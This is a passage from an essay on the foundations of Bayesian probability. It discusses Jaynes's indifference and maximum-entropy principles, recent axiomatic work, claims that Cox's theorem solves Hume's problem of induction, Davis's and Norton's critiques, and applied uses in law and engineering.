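Different hypotheses can change the answer even more. Suppose the attempts are like drawing tickets, without replacement, from a bag with ten winners and ten losers. After seven successes in ten attempts, three winners and seven losers remain, so the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 0.3. All three answers obey the sum and product rules. More data would bring the first two answers closer, since 700 successes in 1,000 attempts give 0.70 and 0.69, but many experiments have far fewer attempts.

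### Jaynes's rules for priors

Jaynes tried to fill this gap with two further principles. One is part (c) of his consistency desideratum, that equivalent states of knowledge get equal plausibilities, which gives each face of a fair die 1/6. Since the proof of the sum and product rules does not use it, someone can accept Cox's theorem and reject part (c). (Van Horn's 2017 theorem, which does lead to equal probabilities, starts from different premises.)

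We can apply the principle only after we have listed the possibilities. Norton repeats an example from Keynes, in which we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Treating the three alike gives France a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together made up the British Isles, and treating "France" and "the British Isles" alike gives France 1/2. Someone who knows both descriptions could use either list, so the same state of knowledge can give France either probability.

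Most people blame the principle of indifference for this, but Norton considers the principle a truism and blames the assumption that support must be a probability. If France has the same support as Ireland, and also the same as the British Isles, then Ireland has the same support as the British Isles. Repeating the argument leads him to propose that, in complete ignorance, every uncertain proposition has the same middle value. His proposal gives up the sum rule, so it can't supply a prior.

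Jaynes's other principle, maximum entropy, covers information that does not treat the possibilities alike. We choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know. Suppose all we know about a die is that its average should be 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The solution is

pᵢ = e^(0.371i) / Z,

where i is the number on the face and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before, rising from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, has the same average but an entropy of 0.69 nats instead of 1.61. Choosing that distribution would mean ruling out four faces for no reason.

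Cox's theorem does not justify this step either, so maximum entropy needs its own axioms. Bayes' theorem needs a statement about the die to condition on, whereas "the average should be 4.5" restricts the probabilities themselves. If we learn instead that 1,000 past rolls averaged 4.5, we can condition on that, but the answer then depends on our prior for the ways the die might be loaded.

### Axioms for maximum entropy

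John Shore and Rodney Johnson published such axioms in 1980. In 1995 Jos Uffink showed that these axioms do not single out maximum entropy, because a family of other rules also satisfies them. The latest attempt to close this gap comes from Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*. They consider rules that start from a prior and some constraints and select a distribution that meets the constraints. Their guiding idea is that equivalent statements of a problem should lead to the same answer.

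Their example is estimating how many people are in each room of a building. The first three conditions are:

1. News about the first floor does not change the estimates for the other floors, if nothing connects them.
2. If the information concerns only the totals for each floor, the estimated totals are the same as they would be if nobody had divided the floors into rooms.
3. In that case, the way a floor's total divides among its rooms does not depend on the total.

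Trésor and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions such as continuity, the rule must minimise an f-divergence from the prior. The f-divergences are a large family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Two more conditions narrow the family. The fourth extends the third to cases where we also have separate information about how the people on a floor divide among its rooms, but it still leaves a range of divergences. The fifth is roughly the same requirement for any weighted total, such as the occupants' combined rent, though the formal version lets the prior change with the weights. Only the Kullback–Leibler divergence meets all five.

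The die shows how much depends on the fifth condition. Another f-divergence, which meets the first four, is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ, where q is the prior. If we start with 1/6 for each face and learn that the roll is even, both divergences give 1/3 to each even face, as Bayes' theorem does. Trésor and colleagues prove that every f-divergence agrees with Bayes' theorem in this way. But when the information is an average of 4.5, the two give different answers:

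| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Squared differences | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |

Someone who is not convinced by the condition about weighted totals therefore has no reason from these axioms to prefer the first row. The condition is less obvious than the principle that news about one floor should not affect another, and it does not seem to be just a restatement of the same problem.

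The prior also remains open. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the same as maximising entropy only if the prior is uniform, and Trésor and colleagues get a uniform prior only by also assuming that renaming the rooms changes nothing. They recognise that this is the principle of indifference again. The assumption gives a uniform prior only for finite lists, because a continuous quantity has no standard uniform distribution. Their axioms therefore do not help with the wine and water puzzle, where the unknown is a continuous ratio.

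Trésor and colleagues see their work as continuing Cox's and Knuth's. But they assume the sum rule that Cox and Knuth wanted to derive, because their own rule selects among distributions that are already additive.

### Is the problem of induction solved?

David Hume argued that logic gives us no reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, claims that Jaynes's approach offers a "complete logical solution" to this problem. On this view, induction only has to revise probabilities coherently as evidence comes in, which Bayes' theorem does, and it does not have to assume that nature is uniform.

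Costa's main example is the sunrise. Suppose the sun has risen on 10,000 days in a row, and nobody knows anything else about it. Laplace's method uses the uniform prior for θ, the chance of a sunrise on any given day. Harold Jeffreys instead put half of the prior probability on a law that the sun always rises (θ = 1) and spread the other half uniformly. Their conclusions are very different:

| Prior | Probability of no sunrise tomorrow | Probability that the sun always rises |
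|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 10,002 | 0 |
| Half on the law | about 1 in 100 million | 0.9999 |

(With Jeffreys's prior, the probability of the law after n sunrises is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Costa's appendix has this formula, but one passage in the main text has n + 3 in the denominator by mistake.)

Other coherent priors lead to predictions that differ even more. Someone who considers every possible sequence of sunrises and failures equally probable gives tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 1/2, however many they have seen. Someone who treats sunrises as winning tickets drawn without replacement from a bag of known contents expects failure more strongly with each success. Both are coherent, so we can't appeal to coherence if Hume asks why we shouldn't reason as they do.

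Costa says that the uniform prior's answer for tomorrow is the one that "maximizes coherence", but Jeffreys's is just as coherent. Costa also recommends never giving an empirical hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1, but the uniform prior gives "the sun always rises" a probability of 0 from the start.

Near the end, Costa concedes that logic does not determine the prior, and that no real list of hypotheses is sure to be complete. These concessions are sensible, but they undo the claim to have solved Hume's problem. A suitable prior already contains a principle of induction, so Costa is right that someone with such a prior needs no separate principle to learn from the next sunrise.

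### Davis on priests and babies

Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, accepts the premises of Cox's theorem for the sake of argument, but concludes that the theorem gives people who build AI systems or models of human thought very little reason to use probability.

Cox's theorem guarantees only that some probability distribution fits a coherent set of judgements. A distribution over k statements can need 2ᵏ − 1 separate numbers, which is more than a million for 20 statements. A usable model needs far fewer, usually because many of the statements are independent of each other, but the theorem does not show that they are.

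Davis imagines a job test with ten questions and a pass mark of five. Ninety per cent of those who pass get the job, and 90 per cent of those who fail do not. The rule "whoever passes gets the job" is right 90 per cent of the time. A network that links each of the ten answers directly to the decision has 1,024 probabilities to estimate, which Davis thinks would take about a million past cases. Adding that the rule holds with probability 0.9 turns it into a probabilistic model but makes it no more useful.

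The other reason is that many models are coherent, including some absurd ones. Davis imagines showing people photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all male, and asking how probable it is that all 400,000 priests are male. In one model, "all male" and "all female" each start with probability 0.1, and the rest is spread evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs, the probability of "all male" is 0.6. In a second model, each priest is independently male or female with probability 1/2. Seeing the photographs then doesn't change the probabilities for the other priests, and the probability that all 400,000 are male is still only 1 in 2³⁹⁹⁹⁸⁹.

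The second model is useless for priests, but if the photographs show babies born in Brazil last year, it is about right and the first is absurd. Cox's theorem permits either model in either case. Maximum entropy doesn't help, since applying it to the sex of each individual gives the second model in both cases. Applying it to other variables might give the first model, but Davis sees no way to get the first model for priests and the second for babies from the principle alone.

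Very odd judgements can be coherent. Suppose somebody gives "all priests are male" a probability of 0.1 at first, 0.9 after one photograph, 0.9 after two, and 0.1 after three. This person may believe that the experimenter will almost certainly show exactly two photographs if all priests are male and none otherwise, and that more than two are equally improbable either way. A third photograph then returns the probability to 0.1.

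Davis agrees that someone with a well-founded probabilistic model will usually do best to apply the standard rules of probability to it. He objects to treating the theorem as a reason to expect such a model, or as a reason not to try other methods. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theorem, though Cox himself claimed to have found only the rules of inference.

### Norton's local facts

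Priests and babies call for different models because of facts about the world. A single institution decides who may become a priest, but nobody decides the sex of every baby in Brazil. Norton's material theory of induction holds that facts of this kind are what justify inductive inferences. He argues against any universal calculus in four steps:

1. An inductive logic has to favour some possibilities over others that are equally consistent with the evidence. Otherwise it would be only deductive logic.
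2. It therefore relies on something about the world that could have been false.
3. The logic is reliable only where that condition holds.
4. No such condition holds everywhere. Nineteenth-century philosophers looked for one under the name of the uniformity of nature, but every version was either false or so hedged that it was empty.

Norton gives examples of people using probability without the facts to support it. The "doomsday argument" starts from the single fact that the world has lasted t years. If it lasts T years in all, and we could equally well be living in any of them, the probability of finding ourselves in year t is 1/T. This is ten times greater if the world ends now than if it lasts until year 10t, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that it ends now rather than in year 10t by ten. Norton thinks so little evidence cannot support such a strong conclusion.

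A Bayesian can reply that facts of this kind belong in the background information C, on which every plausibility in Cox's theorem is conditional. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* illustrates this with Julius Caesar and the Hindu god Vishnu. If Caesar did not prefer his left hand, we may infer that he preferred his right or used both equally. Vishnu has four arms, so ruling out one leaves three. The same rules of probability apply in both cases, but with different background information. Likewise, the doomsday argument fails if nothing in C supports treating our year as a random draw from the world's history.

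The reply works well when the background facts determine the probabilities. If we know that a machine draws tickets from a bag without replacing them, C contains that fact and the answer of 0.3 follows. The reply works less well for a fact like "the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2", which can go into C but does not determine the probability that there is more wine than water. Any rule that turned such facts into priors would be a universal rule of induction, which Norton says cannot exist. He also mentions systems with outcomes to which no probability measure applies, and adding background information would not give them one.

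Cox's rules by themselves, however, may not be the kind of calculus that Norton's argument excludes. They allow priors on which past success makes future success more probable, less probable or neither, and they do not favour any of these priors over the others. By Norton's first step, they are not yet an inductive logic. They become one only when somebody adds a prior, which brings in the local facts. A Bayesian can therefore keep the sum and product rules for every subject that has definite propositions and single-number plausibilities, while accepting that no universal rule determines what to expect.

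Norton also objects to every proof that beliefs must be probabilities. The premises of a valid proof are at least as strong as its conclusion, so he thinks we might as well assume the conclusion. But the premises of every proof in geometry are also at least as strong as its conclusion. A proof can still persuade people if they find each premise easier to judge than the conclusion.

### Two appeals to Cox from 2026

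Some recent applied work overstates what Cox's theorem settles. In law, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that courts compare the plausibility of the two sides' explanations without calculating probabilities. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the two approaches are compatible, because anyone who makes such comparisons coherently is in effect using the odds on one explanation against the other. Lazic relies mainly on Cox's theorem to support this claim.

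Lazic represents plausibilities by real numbers and lists five requirements: respect for propositional logic, agreement with common sense, the same result by every route, use of all the relevant admissible evidence, and equal plausibilities for equivalent states of knowledge. These are close to Jaynes's desiderata, but they are not enough for the proof, which also requires that the plausibilities of the parts determine that of the whole, that F is continuous and strictly increasing, and that there are enough values.

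The density assumption is probably the least of these problems, since courts hear an open-ended variety of cases. Using a single number needs more defence. Lazic calls it natural and convenient, but a court often has to distinguish how far the evidence favours one side from how much evidence there is. This is a common reason for wanting two numbers.

In a murder trial where nobody has found a body, Lazic suggests accounting for the missing evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, so that a ratio of 100 might become 10. This conflicts with the product rule, under which the posterior odds are the prior odds times the full ratio. Someone who follows Cox would instead include the hypothesis that the victim is alive, and work out the probability of finding no body under each hypothesis.

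A second example concerns a plaintiff who has to establish two independent claims, each with probability 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.49. Lazic doubts that the court should calculate this, since the law requires each claim to meet the standard separately, and adds that the odds, (0.7/0.3)² or 5.4 to 1, favour the plaintiff anyway. But those odds compare "both true" with "both false" and leave out the probability of 0.42 that exactly one is true. If the plaintiff loses when either claim fails, the odds are 0.49 to 0.51. Both calculations follow the rules of probability, but they favour different sides because they use different rival hypotheses.

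*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, a review for engineers, says that mathematical proofs have shown Bayesian reasoning to be the only consistent way to handle uncertainty. It states more of the proof's assumptions than Lazic does, including transitivity and a link between the probability of a statement and that of its denial, as well as the three premises mentioned earlier. But its summary of the theorem omits density and any condition on smoothness or strict increase.

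These omissions matter little in mechanics, where a typical unknown is the stiffness of an artery wall. Stiffness can take any value in a range, so there are plenty of propositions, and engineers have good reasons to average over its possible values. But Cox's theorem does not supply their priors. The review recommends basing them on earlier experiments, on models of how a material varies from place to place, or on maximum entropy. For example, if an engineer knows only the mean and variance of an unbounded quantity, maximum entropy gives the normal distribution. Each of these methods needs a separate justification, which the uniqueness of the sum and product rules does not provide.

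### When no hypothesis fits

Statisticians usually check whether a model fits the data, and this check may not be a case of updating by Bayes' theorem. Suppose that in the experiment with seven successes in ten attempts, all the successes came first. If the model assumes that the chance of success is constant and the attempts are independent, the order makes no difference. The uniform prior still gives a probability of 0.67 for success on the next attempt, although a person looking at the record would suspect that something had broken after the seventh.

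A statistician might check the model by asking how often it would produce a record with all the successes together and all the failures together. Seven successes and three failures can come in 120 orders, all equally probable under the model, and only two of them fit this pattern. The probability is 1/60, low enough to make one look for another model. This calculation uses no prior and no rival hypothesis.

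A Bayesian can object that we are implicitly using a rival hypothesis. All 120 orders are equally improbable under a constant chance, and we single out the tidy ones because a breakdown would explain them. It would be better to state that hypothesis, for example that the apparatus works perfectly until it breaks and then always fails, with every number of successes from 0 to 10 equally probable. The exact record then has probability 1/11, compared with 1/1,320 under a constant chance with a uniform prior. Even if the breakdown hypothesis had a prior probability of only 0.01, its probability is now 0.55, and the probability of success on the next attempt falls to 0.30, from 0.67 under a constant chance alone.

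This works if somebody thought of breakdowns in advance. Otherwise, the hypothesis had no prior probability for Bayes' theorem to update. One can reserve some prior probability for "something else", but that hypothesis has no definite likelihood because it makes no specific prediction.

Davis's example of the babies raises the same problem. After enough photographs of boys, a sensible person will conclude that the experimenter is not choosing babies at random. One can build this possibility into the model from the start, along with every other way the experiment might mislead. But Davis points out that the less we know, the more complicated such models become, and that most of their priors are arbitrary.

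In Cox's notation, the assumption that the chance of success is constant is part of C, which the reasoner takes as given. New data add to the given information but never remove anything from it. A statistician who drops this assumption after seeing the record is replacing C, and the sum and product rules do not determine when to do that or what to replace it with.
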